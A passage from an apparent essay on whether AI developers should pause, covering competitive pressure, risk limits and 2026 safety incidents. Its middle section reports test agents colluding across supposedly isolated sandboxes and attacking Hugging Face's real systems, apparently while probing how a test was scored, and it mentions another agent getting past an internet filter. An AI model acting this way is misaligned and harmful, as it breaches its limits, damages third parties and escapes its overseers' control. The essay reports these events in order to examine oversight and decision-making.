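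OpenAI had firmer evidence when it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September, because it had already seen the fault it feared. It had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By delaying, OpenAI gave up sales and left its customers without a better product, but it could still release the model once it had fixed the fault.

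### The cost of pausing alone

A developer that stops while others continue may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

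The old promise resembled a precautionary rule because it depended only on the danger and the safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic also considers what would happen if it paused, as someone maximising expected value would. This can be right if a less careful company would soon build the same system anyway, but any developer has an interest in believing that its rivals are less careful. The new policy also permits Anthropic to carry on when competition is closest, which may be when safety work is most rushed.

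Suppose two companies each put the chance of catastrophe at 4 per cent if both continue, 5 per cent if only their own company pauses, and 1 per cent if both pause. Neither should pause alone, although both would be much safer if they paused together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a way to address this problem in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow its pace and promised to match that commitment.

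Others gave more weight to the downsides of a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the whole industry need not slow down, and pointed out that his company had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). He also promised never to "stifle" AI. He mainly wanted to avoid losing progress, but he accepted some precautions. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Because the agreement is not legally enforceable, it gives a company little assurance that its rivals will bear the same burdens.

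None of these positions follows from fear or expected value alone. Someone who fears a catastrophe may oppose a pause because she thinks it would put a more reckless developer in the lead, while a person calculating expected value may support one if she thinks the danger is 5 per cent and a year's delay would halve it. Both need to work out whether a pause would reduce the danger, and the public statements contain little evidence about that.

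Some people would prefer a limit on the risk any developer may take. Häggström discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said in 2023 he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because small risks add up, as they did for the regulator who approved 100 AI systems one at a time. He also thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. Given the record of 2026, it is hard to see how they could do that for the largest dangers.

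### What the summer's incidents showed

Until 2026, people who feared that AI systems would escape their limits relied mainly on theory and small experiments. In July, OpenAI was testing agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps on their own) on cyberattacks when they broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly.

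A forecaster who doubted that AI agents would cooperate in an unauthorised attack should now change her mind. Oversight was also slow. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public. A faster or more destructive attack could have done its damage long before then.

The step from these incidents to extinction is much larger. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test would be scored, not to harm people or gain lasting power, and OpenAI stopped them. Nobody has observed what a far more capable system would do or whether people could stop it, and a full test would create the danger it was meant to measure.

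Pausing to learn is most useful if developers decide beforehand what they need to find out. In late September OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models, after an agent got past a filter meant to restrict its access to the internet. The company said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. If it does not say what evidence would make it confident, the people under pressure to resume will also judge whether they have learned enough.

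In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that executives approve AI systems under time pressure, using long safety documents that they may not understand and that other AI systems may have helped write. They propose that the decision-maker write down why she thinks the system is safe, what she does not understand and what would change her mind. Others could then question her to check whether she understands the argument.

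Their form also lets the decision maker record unease she can't yet explain, which her colleagues use as a prompt to look for a flaw in the safety argument. This is close to what the council could do with a frightened member, although here an engineer can look for the flaw before the executive can say what it is. Barrett and colleagues have tried the method on only two scenarios, one about an invented robotics company and one based on a book's argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They have not yet tested whether it helps real executives make better decisions.
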